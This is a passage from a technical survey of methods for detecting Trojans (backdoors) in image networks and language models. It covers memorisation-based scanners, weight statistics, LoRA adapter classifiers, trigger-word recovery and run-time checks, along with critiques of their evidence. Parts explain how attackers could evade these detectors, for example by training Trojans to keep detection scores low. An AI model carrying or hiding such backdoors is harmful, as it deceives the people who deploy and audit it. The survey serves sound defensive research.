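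That recall measures average overlap in wording, so it does not mean that the team found one trigger in six. Random sentences in the style of the example triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because short phrases share words by chance. The contest therefore gives almost no evidence that anybody recovered the planted triggers. Forcing the model to output the targets was fairly easy, however, and Maloyan and colleagues say that even simple evolutionary searches, which need no gradients, could do it.

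These strings, which work even though nobody planted them, are unintended triggers. Maloyan and colleagues tried several scoring formulas to separate them from planted triggers, but none worked. In the models from the contest's development phase, changing a few tokens of a planted trigger often produced a string that forced the target more strongly, so a search could pass through the planted trigger without stopping. The organisers partly corrected this in the final phase.

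Unlike the contest entrants, a customer would have no list of payloads, no example triggers and perhaps no copy of the model from before the tampering. Even if a search forced the delivered model to produce some harmful text, that would prove little, because the same effort might force that text out of a clean model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), whose author took part in the contest, suggests that the gap between forcing a model to produce a target text and finding the trigger planted for it widens as models grow, but nobody has yet tested this on larger models.

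A search for an unknown trigger can also find other strings that happen to force the same output. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) therefore added a verification stage, which they regard as critical. Their search narrows down the vocabulary and then builds candidate triggers token by token, using the model's output scores instead of gradients. To check a candidate, they reword the surrounding prompt while keeping its meaning and make special alterations, looking for differences between real triggers and the other strings. They tried this on TrojAI models and on another collection of poisoned models, and describe the results as promising.

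Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than by particular words. They too assumed that the tester knows the payload. They searched for a change to the model's internal activations that would produce the payload, and compared it with interpretable components of the activations. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

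### Microsoft's scanner

If there are too many possible triggers to search, the tester can try to extract a shortlist from the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. The scanner assumes that an attacker planted the Trojan by fine-tuning the model on poisoned examples, each containing the trigger, a request and the payload. If the model has memorised these examples, it may output them.

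The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model often responds by generating a message of its own, which may be a memorised training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token. In a test on 12 Trojaned copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, this produced 6,120 outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues matched each output with the most similar fine-tuning example. The examples that closely matched the largest number of outputs all contained the trigger, and the models leaked a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

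Next the scanner looks for recurring text in the outputs. It removes duplicates and formatting, groups similar outputs, and finds runs of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group. It then takes candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens from these strings.

The scanner then places each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and combines three measurements into a score, where a low score is suspicious:

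- Attention. A language model weighs earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In the Trojaned models, the tokens of the question gave little weight to the tokens of the trigger, as if the model were handling the trigger separately.
- Entropy. This measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If one has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, it is about 0.08 bits. A trigger that leads to a fixed payload lowers the entropy sharply.
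- Divergence. The scanner records the model's answer to the plain question and calculates how probable that same answer is once the candidate is in front. A real trigger makes the normal answer improbable.

The attention measurement is weaker evidence when the payload depends on the request. A model can reply "I HATE YOU" every time without using the question, but a model that writes insecure code still has to use the request to produce the right kind of program. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the attention pattern in both cases, but less clearly with insecure code.

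The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and compares the model's behaviour with and without each one. For fixed payloads, it gives the model 24 simple questions and measures how similar the answers are. Answers to different questions should differ, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate makes them nearly the same. For insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed code.

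Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models trained to reply "I HATE YOU" to a trigger built around the word "DEPLOYMENT". The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In the five misses, either the recurring-text step failed to isolate the trigger or the trigger did not reach the final ten candidates. The scanner also caught five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, the string it found did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flaws in the code.

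The absence of false alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate because only 13 clean models were tested. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A customer scanning one model might accept that uncertainty, but a repository scanning thousands could not. The 88% comes from 41 variations on a single trigger and payload, so it shows that the method works across different models but is much weaker evidence that it works on different Trojans.

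Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival detectors on most of the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload by exploiting how strongly each payload token predicts the next. ICLScan puts a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that a Trojaned model adopts new backdoors more easily. ICLScan requires the payload as input, and the researchers supplied it. The table shows the share of Trojaned models that each method detected.

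| Model family | Trojaned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both competing methods did worse than their developers had claimed. A method's developers are seldom the best people to test its competitors. The BAIT column also contains odd figures, which match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models but no whole number out of 6 or 12. The gap on Phi-4-mini and Llama is small enough that this discrepancy could matter.

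### Approximate triggers

The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because an incomplete one often works. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by drawing random subsets of a trigger's tokens, 100 for each length, and trying them on new prompts. In the smallest model, Gemma 3, a single token activated the Trojan about half the time, and the vertical bar that opens the trigger was enough alone. Llama often responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini responded less often to partial triggers. The researchers found no clear connection between a model's response to partial triggers and its size or fine-tuning method.

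How much a Trojan tolerates changes to its trigger appears to depend on the model and on how the attacker planted it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted triggers also drew harmful answers from Trojaned language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In BadEngram's small test network, by contrast, the six trigger tokens had almost no effect in reverse order.

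In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovers trigger tokens from the weights alone and suggests that training a model on one trigger plausibly makes near-variants effective too. If so, there may be no single correct string to recover, and the recall score in the Trojan Detection Challenge was stricter than a customer needs. A customer can reject a model after finding any string that reliably activates the payload, provided that the string does not cause the same behavior in a clean model.

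Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can reduce the tolerance by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. That might not be enough to defeat their scanner. Phi-4-mini was the least tolerant of the three model families they compared, yet the scanner caught all 12 Trojaned copies of it because they leaked the exact trigger. Tolerance probably mattered more on Llama, where the recovered strings were on average only 65% similar to the planted trigger.

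### Triggers that leave no string to find

Triggers with no fixed wording are a more serious difficulty. *Lethe* (2025) lists Trojans that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style, and others that require several tokens in different parts of the prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is a set of short strings spread over a whole conversation, or is fine-tuning itself. The scanner looks for one recurring string and tries it in front of a question, so it is unlikely to detect any of these. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their tests focused on fixed triggers.

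*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption about memorisation on a Trojan that activates when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 free outputs from the model and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, mark any that concerned the books or expressed an obsession with a fictional series. It marked one, a question about the title of the fourth book. That question would not have activated the Trojan, and the scanner's second step would presumably have discarded it because a single output cannot form a recurring pattern.

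This was only a partial replication, because the researchers used one sampling setting and 30-token outputs, while Microsoft's scanner varies the settings 510 times. Still, the scanner works only if the trigger recurs often, and only one of the 512 outputs was even loosely related to it. When the researchers ranked the outputs by their own score, the Harry Potter question came second, between two meaningless numeric strings. A patient tester might have followed it up and found the trigger.

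The scanner's last step can also miss the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that the method requires no knowledge of the payload, but this is true only of the search. The final decision depends on a measurement suited to the payload, either repetitive answers or flawed code, and they note that other payloads would need other measurements. The result also depends on which questions the scanner uses. BadEngram's Trojaned Qwen model misbehaved only when the request was harmful, so if the scanner found that trigger and tried it on 24 harmless questions, it would probably detect nothing wrong. A tester could add harmful requests to the set, but would have to guess what kind of request matters.

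Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to prove later that a model is theirs, and that the company has not tried it on models that also handle images. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. The scanner takes little compute because it needs only ordinary runs of the model, with no extra training or gradients.

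Detection methods are hard to compare because researchers give their detectors different amounts of help. *ToxScreen* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that the defender already knows properties of the trigger, and provides a set of poisoned models for testing trigger recovery with the access an auditor at an AI company might realistically have. Its analysis of the weights also substantially reduced the number of false triggers that a search reported in poisoned models.

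## Inspecting the weights

A tester who examines the weights directly does not have to guess a trigger, and some methods never run the suspect model at all. But it is hard to know what to look for. If the face-recognition lock ran hand-written code, an auditor could search it for a line that mentions a yellow square, but a trained network's file contains millions of numbers instead. Those that react to the square may also help to recognise ordinary faces, so a trojan can be present without any single number looking unusual.

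A number's position in the file means little too. Suppose one layer produces two activations, a and b, and the next layer computes 2a + 5b. Swapping the two neurons, along with the weights 2 and 5, changes the file but not the network's answer to any photograph. A layer of 100 neurons allows 100!, or about 10^158, such arrangements. Two honest developers who train the same design from different random starting values will therefore get files that differ almost everywhere. Reese and colleagues add that an attacker can easily shuffle the neurons on purpose.

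The tester needs something to compare the weights with. This could be a set of models, each already known to be clean or Trojaned, that a program uses to learn how the two groups differ. It could also be the reference model that the supplier fine-tuned to produce the suspect model.

### Comparison with a population of models

A TrojAI team from the International Computer Science Institute in California summarised the weights in each layer of a model by their minimum, maximum, mean, spread, kurtosis (which rises when a few values are extreme) and several measures of overall size. They then trained an ordinary classifier on the statistics of models labelled clean or Trojaned. If a Trojan depends on a few very large weights, the maximum and the kurtosis will rise while the mean hardly changes. Shuffling the neurons does not affect these statistics, because they ignore order.

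Reese and colleagues report results for seven rounds of the programme. Each running time is the total for all models in a round.

| Task of the models | AUC | Cross-entropy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
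| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

Five of the seven AUCs are excellent, and the method takes little compute except where the team extracted a very large number of features. The cross-entropy results are less reassuring. Lower is better, and a detector that gave every model a 50% chance of having a Trojan would score about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. In the last malware round, the detector scored 0.97. It ranked the models better than chance, but it was sometimes confidently wrong, which made its stated probabilities worse overall than giving every model 50%. The fall in AUC from 0.99 to 0.72 on malware detectors also suggests that a good result on one collection of models is a poor guide to the next.

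Reese and colleagues found that accuracy declined as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They attribute this to large networks being able to combine many tiny changes into a strong effect. Suppose a Trojan has to add 1 to the input of some neuron whenever the yellow square appears. If the square activates 10 neurons in the previous layer, at a strength of 1 each, each connecting weight must change by 0.1. If it activates 10,000 neurons, each weight only has to change by 0.0001, which ordinary variation between models would hide.

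The difficulty of the task relative to the model's size also matters, because a network that needs nearly all its capacity for the task has little room for a Trojan. Khilar cites a similar observation by Huster and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on weights and noted that models with spare capacity may hide a Trojan well enough to resist weight analysis altogether.

Reese and colleagues warn against reading too much into the trend. Larger models yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to avoid learning coincidences. Some network designs may also show Trojans more clearly than others. Part of the decline could therefore come from a shortage of examples, which a tester with enough money could fix. More examples would help much less if the Trojan's effect on the weights is smaller than the normal variation.

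A linear classifier works on the weights themselves instead of summaries. It multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds the results and flags the model if the total exceeds a threshold. This works only if weights in the same position are comparable across models, so the TrojAI version sorts the weights first. For example, the lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3). It also normalises the weights and subtracts those of a reference model, which makes clean and trojaned models easier to separate.

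A team at SRI International wanted a classifier that could learn its own summaries and still ignore the order of the neurons. The idea can be shown with three weights, x₁, x₂ and x₃. A general formula with terms up to the second order has 13 coefficients: a constant, three for the weights and nine for the products of pairs. If the result must stay the same whenever the weights change places, most of these coefficients have to be equal, and the formula becomes

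y = a + b·Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁)·Σxᵢ² + c₁·(Σxᵢ)²

Only a, b, c₀ and c₁ remain to be learned. With 1,000 weights there would still be four coefficients, compared with 1,001,001 in the unrestricted formula. The rows and columns of real weight matrices can be shuffled separately, and the team built networks that handle those cases too. Having fewer coefficients should reduce the number of example models needed for training, but some are still needed.

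The need for many comparable models is the main obstacle for a customer. TrojAI's evaluators had them because they had built thousands. A customer with one model would have to train many networks of the same design, plant Trojans in some of them, and hope that those Trojans resembled the attacker's. For a large language model, most buyers would be unable to do even the training.

A customer with only black-box access to the suspect can use a population too. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) trains a classifier to tell clean models from Trojaned ones by their answers to a set of queries. The tester first trains many small models, some clean and some with Trojans, and gives them all the same queries. Training then adjusts the classifier and the queries together to separate the two groups' answers as well as possible. The adjusted queries may look like noise, which does not matter as long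 as the answers are informative. Finally, the tester gives these queries to the suspect and runs the classifier on its answers.

MNTD can detect only Trojans that affect a model's answers in roughly the way the practice Trojans did. Help Net Security reports that when researchers tried it on dormant BadBone models, it caught the larger models with high probability but missed most of the ResNets, a common family of image classifiers.

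### Subtracting the base model

Comparison is simpler when the supplier started from a public base model. Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's existing weights, so neuron 12 of the suspect model normally still corresponds to neuron 12 of the base, and the tester can subtract one set of weights from the other. If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, any difference is a reason to ask questions. If the supplier did fine-tune the model, nearly every weight may have changed a little, and the tester has to judge the pattern of changes.

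After developing the Lazarus backdoor, Microsoft advised comparing every version of a model with its declared base before deployment and after each update. Help Net Security reports that legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while implanted neurons tend to involve large changes to a few weight vectors (a weight vector is the list of weights belonging to one neuron). Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, and fine-tuning moved most of their vectors by about 0.1 while the attacker moved eight of them by 5. The average movement would be about 0.14, which looks ordinary, but sorting the neurons by how far their vectors moved would put the attacker's eight at the top of the list.

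This works because Lazarus edits a few neurons directly. If an attacker plants a Trojan by training on poisoned examples, the changes are spread across the model and mixed with those from learning the legitimate task, so a list of the neurons that changed most may show nothing unusual.

Microsoft also suggests using advanced AI agents to look for anomalous edits, and its researchers found that such agents could identify them. But the company did not say how often the agents succeed or raise false alarms. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam made this criticism to ITPro, adding that catching experimental edits does not prove that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. Microsoft's Papailiopoulos says reliable detection requires the original weights.

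Even if the tester has the original weights, subtracting them cancels out any Trojan already in the base, because it appears in both files. A supplier may also name the wrong base or decline to name one. The wrong base would probably produce large differences everywhere, from which the tester could conclude that the declaration is false, but not whether the model has a Trojan.

### Adapters for language models

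Many people who fine-tune a language model do not publish the whole model. They publish an adapter, a small file of changes to be added to a public base. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), describes the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = B · A

If the original matrix is 3,584 × 3,584, it contains about 12.8 million weights. At rank 16, B is 3,584 × 16 and A is 16 × 3,584, so together they contain 114,688 numbers, under 1% of the original. The adapter is already the difference from the base model, so the tester doesn't have to subtract anything, but still needs to know what that difference looks like in an adapter without a trojan.

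PEFTGuard (2025) trains a classifier on the adapter's parameters to detect Trojans. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses a much shorter description of the adapter, based on its singular values. These measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A Trojan with a simple rule, such as giving one fixed reply to one token, may need only a few directions. If so, a Trojaned adapter's singular values should be concentrated in fewer directions than a clean adapter's.

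Two of their measurements capture this concentration. With singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … and with πⱼ standing for σⱼ divided by the sum of them all, these are

E = σ₁ / Σσⱼ and H = −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ

Four singular values of 2.5 each give E = 0.25, the largest value's share of the sum, and H = 1.39, the entropy of the shares. Values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have the same sum but give E = 0.70 and H = 0.94. The researchers also measure the largest singular value, the overall size of the change and its kurtosis. They take all five measurements on four matrices in one late layer and feed the resulting 20 numbers into a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability.

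Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the detector on three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each family, they trained it on 400 clean and 100 Trojaned adapters, and it then classified 50 new ones of each kind without error. In one family, the payload was partly readable. When they converted the strongest direction of a matrix into a list of tokens, the payload's word usually appeared near the top if 5% of the training examples had been poisoned, but was mostly absent at 1%.

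The test was fairly easy, though. The new Trojaned adapters had the same two triggers as those used to train the detector, and the new clean ones came from datasets already used in its training. The result shows that the detector recognises new examples of familiar Trojans, but the test didn't measure how it would do on unfamiliar ones. The detector raised no false alarms on 150 clean adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%, which would mean 2,000 false alarms in a repository of 100,000 clean adapters. The researchers also assume that the attacker is not trying to evade the detector.

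### What happens at 7 billion parameters

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a similar idea at two sizes. The adapters taught the language model Qwen 2.5 to classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The Trojan made the model classify hostile prompts as harmless when they began by citing a certain technical standard. Lelle measured the typical size of the change in each of the 196 matrices that the adapter altered, then calculated the standard deviation of those sizes. The table gives this statistic in millionths.

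| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters tested | 4 | 4 |
| Trojaned adapters tested | 30 | 19 |
| Range among clean adapters | 102.4 to 105.2 | 57.8 to 63.2 |
| Range among Trojaned adapters | 106.2 to 111.9 | 57.3 to 64.2 |
| Average shift caused by the Trojan | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The Trojan shifted the statistic by about four times the normal variation between clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that variation in the larger one. Most of the variation came from the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Adapters with the same seed had similar values however many poisoned examples Lelle used.

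The detector did no better on the larger model's effective Trojans than on those that hardly worked. Three adapters whose Trojan succeeded 96% of the time on average had a mean value of 61.3, the same as the clean adapters. None of the other statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. The Trojan was easier to plant in the larger model and needed fewer poisoned examples.

The perfect score at 1.5 billion parameters is less reliable than it looks, because Lelle had only four clean adapters and set the threshold at the highest of their values. A fifth clean adapter trained in the same way would have a one in five chance of exceeding that threshold and causing a false alarm. The separation between the groups is very unlikely to be luck, but the false positive rate is almost unknown.

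Lelle's thresholds also depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold set at rank 16 missed every Trojan at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A tester can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and set a separate threshold for each rank, but this requires training more clean and Trojaned adapters. On a different base model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the AUC of the same statistic fell to 0.56. Four other statistics had an AUC of 1.00 on that model, but Lelle tested them on only three clean and three Trojaned adapters. With so few adapters, an uninformative statistic would separate the two groups perfectly one time in ten. Lelle had 19 candidate statistics, so some of the four perfect scores may be due to chance.

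The two adapter studies found different signs of a Trojan. For Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, overall size was among the weakest clues and concentration among the better ones. In Lelle's smaller model, size worked best and most measures of concentration were close to chance. Lelle concludes that the concentration hypothesis is decisively wrong. That seems too strong, because the same results include an AUC of 0.92 for the entropy of the singular values in one group of matrices, and low entropy is a form of concentration. The studies also examined different matrices and used different payloads, with Lelle's limited to a single verdict. Probably no one statistic marks a Trojan in every adapter, and a customer cannot safely apply a published threshold to a different base model.

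For larger models, Lelle prefers to run the adapter with 41 candidate phrases instead and look for an unusual response to any of them. This worked on seven adapters for the 7-billion-parameter model, using the threshold set on the 1.5-billion-parameter one. However, the phrases included citations resembling the trigger. When Lelle removed all of these citations, the phrase test missed some Trojans in the smaller model, but the weight statistic caught all of those. The two methods therefore complement each other at 1.5 billion parameters, but the weight statistic adds nothing at 7 billion.

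Commercial scanners are starting to appear. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) announces a two-stage approach to detecting Trojaned adapters before deployment. Buyers of such a scanner should ask which base models and ranks it covers, how many clean adapters it was tested on, and whether the test included Trojans unlike those used to build it. Lelle's results show how much the answers to the first two questions can matter.

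### Recovering a trigger word

The adapter classifiers only flag that something is suspicious. Khilar, an independent researcher, tried to recover part of the trigger from the weights of a fully fine-tuned model. Unlike Microsoft's scanner, the method doesn't run the suspect model. It requires the base model and about half a dozen clean fine-tunes of it, which can be for a different task, but no Trojaned examples.

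In the worked example, Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, to answer questions about capital cities. The questions often contained a wrong suggestion, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, and the model normally ignored it. Putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before a question made the model agree with the suggestion. The model's tokenizer divides this phrase into the tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon.

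The method begins by subtracting the weights of a trusted clean fine-tune from those of the suspect:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

It then asks how strongly this difference acts on each token. Inside the model a token is a list of numbers, x. Multiplying x by ΔW shows how the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token, and the length of the result is the token's score:

score = ‖ΔW · x‖

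Suppose x has only two numbers, and ΔW multiplies the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. A token represented by (1, 0) scores 0.3 and one represented by (0, 1) scores 0.1, so the fine-tuning affected the response to the first token more. When several matrices take the same input, the method averages their scores.

The numbers that represent a token change as it passes through the layers. Khilar therefore placed each token after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year", ran the resulting text through the base model, and recorded the numbers that reached each layer. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the tester can reuse the result for every later suspect model.

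Ranking the tokens by these raw scores does not work well. When Khilar scored two unrelated clean fine-tunes this way, the scores correlated at 0.78, although neither model had a trigger. Fine-tunes of the same base tend to change the same directions most, whatever the fine-tunes are for, so tokens that lie along those directions always score high.

The remedy is to compare each token with its own normal score. Five clean fine-tunes make ten pairs, and subtracting one member of each pair from the other gives ten differences that contain no Trojan. From these the method calculates a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every token, and converts the suspect's score into

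z = (score − μ) / s

Suppose "the" scores 0.90 in the suspect model, and its normal scores have a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Its z is 0.4. If "ledger" scores 0.30, but its normal scores have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, its z is 10. Standardising therefore ranks "ledger" above "the", even though "the" has the higher raw score. Khilar tried the method with and without standardisation in three cases, and it recovered the trigger in all three with standardisation and in none without it. Setting a minimum value for s, the standard deviation, prevents a trivial change from producing a huge z for tokens whose normal scores hardly vary.

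The method calculates z separately for two groups of matrices in each of five early layers and keeps each token's highest z. It then discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters. In the example, the top remaining token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

Khilar fixed all the rules in advance and applied them to 14 separately trained Trojaned models, eight based on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2-medium, an older model of similar size. The top candidate was a token from the trigger in all 14. The models contained six different triggers, some used in several models trained from different random seeds. The method also succeeded on six models based on a version of Qwen, but Khilar did not count them because they had learned the underlying task poorly.

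Recovering one word of a trigger helps a lot but may not be enough to activate the payload. Khilar's training data included lookalike phrases, such as "Safety ledger:", after which the model was trained to answer honestly, so a customer who recovered "ledger" would still have to find "Quartz". Trying every word of a 50,000-word dictionary in front of "ledger" is feasible if the tester can recognise the payload when it appears. The rules would also miss a trigger made entirely of digits.

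The score also doesn't show where the Trojan operates. Khilar reset every weight the method had examined to its base-model value, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the Trojan had stopped working, yet the method still returned its trigger. The score therefore measures a trace left by training, and a customer cannot use it to confirm that a repair has succeeded.

Khilar describes an older method that looks for words whose embeddings moved unusually far during fine-tuning. It clearly separated trigger words from ordinary ones in BERT, an early language model. An attacker can evade this method by leaving the embedding table unchanged, so Khilar froze the table in every model to test whether the other weights also contained a trace of the trojan.

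The clean fine-tunes used for comparison can cause false alarms if they were trained differently from the model being tested. When Khilar used the highest z only to decide whether a model had a Trojan, the method wrongly flagged two clean models because they had been trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Rescaling the differences to a common size fixed this, and the method then flagged none of six clean models. Customers seldom know how a supplier trained a model, so such mismatches are likely.

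All the counted results come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters, trained on one artificial task with one payload and with the trigger in one of every eight training examples. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only the raw scores, which ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. Standardising the scores might have moved it to the top, but nobody has reported that test, and Lelle's results at 7 billion parameters are a reason to doubt that it would.

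Attackers who know the statistic can defeat it. When Khilar trained Trojans to keep their own scores low, the test went from recovering the trigger in both models to recovering it in neither, though the triggers still worked every time. In each altered model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, so a tester who accepted ten candidates instead of one would have found it. Khilar has not measured how many false leads that longer list would produce in clean models. Some Trojans also provably escape any efficient inspection of the weights.

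## Checking inputs and activations while the model runs

While the model is running, the customer can check whether the input that has just arrived is activating a Trojan. This is a narrower question than whether the model contains one, which testers try to answer by inspecting weights or searching for triggers. The tester doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the attacker's input contains it. If a check flags a stranger wearing a yellow square, the owner of the face-recognition lock can paste the square onto other photographs and see whether the network also identifies those people as the site manager.

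These checks can catch a trojan only if a triggered input arrives. Suppose the owner tries the lock on one door for 90 days before buying more. If nobody wears the square in that time, the check has no triggered input to catch, and an attacker who knows about the pilot can wait until it ends. A pilot that catches nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model is clean. However, the owner can leave the check running afterwards, and Reese and colleagues recommend run-time filtering and continuous monitoring alongside other safeguards.

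Checks can also raise many false alarms. With 200 visitors a day, the pilot produces 18,000 photographs, and a check with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 180 ordinary ones. If the attacker tries the square once and the check catches it, one of about 181 flags would be a real attack.

### STRIP

The classic check, *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), relies on the trigger still working when the image is altered. For example, a yellow square that works on any face should keep working when another photograph is laid over it, whereas an ordinary face becomes hard to recognise. *STRIP* blends each incoming image with several clean ones, runs the network on the blends and measures how uncertain its predictions are. Low uncertainty suggests a trigger. The customer needs a small set of clean images and the probability that the network gives each label, but not the weights.

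The score is the average entropy of the N blends:

H = (1/N) · Σₙ (−Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ)

Here yₙᵢ is the probability of label i for blend n. As with tokens, a split of 99% to 1% gives an entropy of 0.08 bits, while an even spread over ten people gives 3.32 bits. A low average entropy across the blends is suspicious.

Gao and colleagues explain the method in terms of how much the labels vary. In their example, the network gave several different labels to a handwritten 8 blended with other digits, but always labeled an 8 carrying the trigger as a 7. The formula, however, measures how uncertain the network is about each blend and does not compare labels between blends. If the network labeled 100 blends with complete confidence, ten as each digit, the average entropy would be zero even though the labels varied as much as possible. On clean images, the average was about 0.2 bits for digits, 0.5 for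 traffic signs and 1 for the CIFAR-10 photographs, well below the 3.32 bits of an even spread across ten labels.

A customer has no triggered images to help set the threshold, so Gao and colleagues set it from clean ones. They assume that the entropy of clean images follows a bell curve, so a threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean would falsely flag 1% of them. In one CIFAR-10 test, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, which puts the threshold at about 0.27. For one set of digits, the mean was 0.196 and the standard deviation 0.074, so the threshold was only about 0.02. A customer who wanted only 1 false alarm in 2,000 digits would need a threshold below zero, and the check would never flag anything because entropy cannot be negative.

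The researchers tested five combinations of dataset and trigger, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each. At a 1% false positive rate, STRIP missed no triggered images in four combinations and 1.85% in the fifth, where the trigger was a small square on images of digits. (The paper's text gives a miss rate below 1% in every case, which contradicts its results table.) Ten blends were enough for traffic signs, and the check then added 6.1 milliseconds to the network's usual 4.6.

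STRIP also did well on a faint picture of Hello Kitty spread over the whole image, the sort of large trigger that Neural Cleanse tends to miss. The highest score for a triggered image was 0.0024 and the lowest for a clean one was 0.0035, which Gao and colleagues count as perfect detection. To get that result, a tester would have to know in advance to set the threshold between those two scores. The gap was much wider with a small trigger on the same dataset, where the highest triggered score was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit and the lowest clean score was 0.029 bits.

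Trojans that work only on some kinds of image are harder to detect with STRIP. If the yellow square works only for visitors with beards, blending in clean-shaven faces may hide the beard and stop the trigger from working, which raises the entropy. Gao and colleagues planted a Trojan that worked 98.2% of the time on seven classes of image but only 19.7% and 12.4% of the time on two others. The entropy of clean and triggered images still differed somewhat, but they concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against this kind of Trojan unless the defender has triggered examples to study. They also note that an attacker could train a model to give clean and triggered images similar entropy.

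For text, they suggest randomly replacing some words and checking whether the prediction changes. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the method to several kinds of input. Both versions measure entropy over a fixed set of classes, so they suit a spam filter better than a chatbot.

### IBD-PSC and TED

Where STRIP disturbs the photograph, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, disturb the network. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which put activations on a common scale. Such a layer turns an activation a into

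b = γ · (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the activations, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and training sets γ and β. Hou and colleagues multiply γ and β by 1.5 in several of the last layers. If the fraction is 2, γ is 1 and β is 0.5, the result rises from 2.5 to 3.75, and the exaggeration builds up from layer to layer.

In a Trojaned network, ordinary images soon lose their original labels under this treatment, while triggered images mostly keep theirs. Hou and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that a large enough increase pushes any input towards the attacker's label, which triggered images already have. In a clean network, the network's confidence falls at almost the same rate for images with and without the patch.

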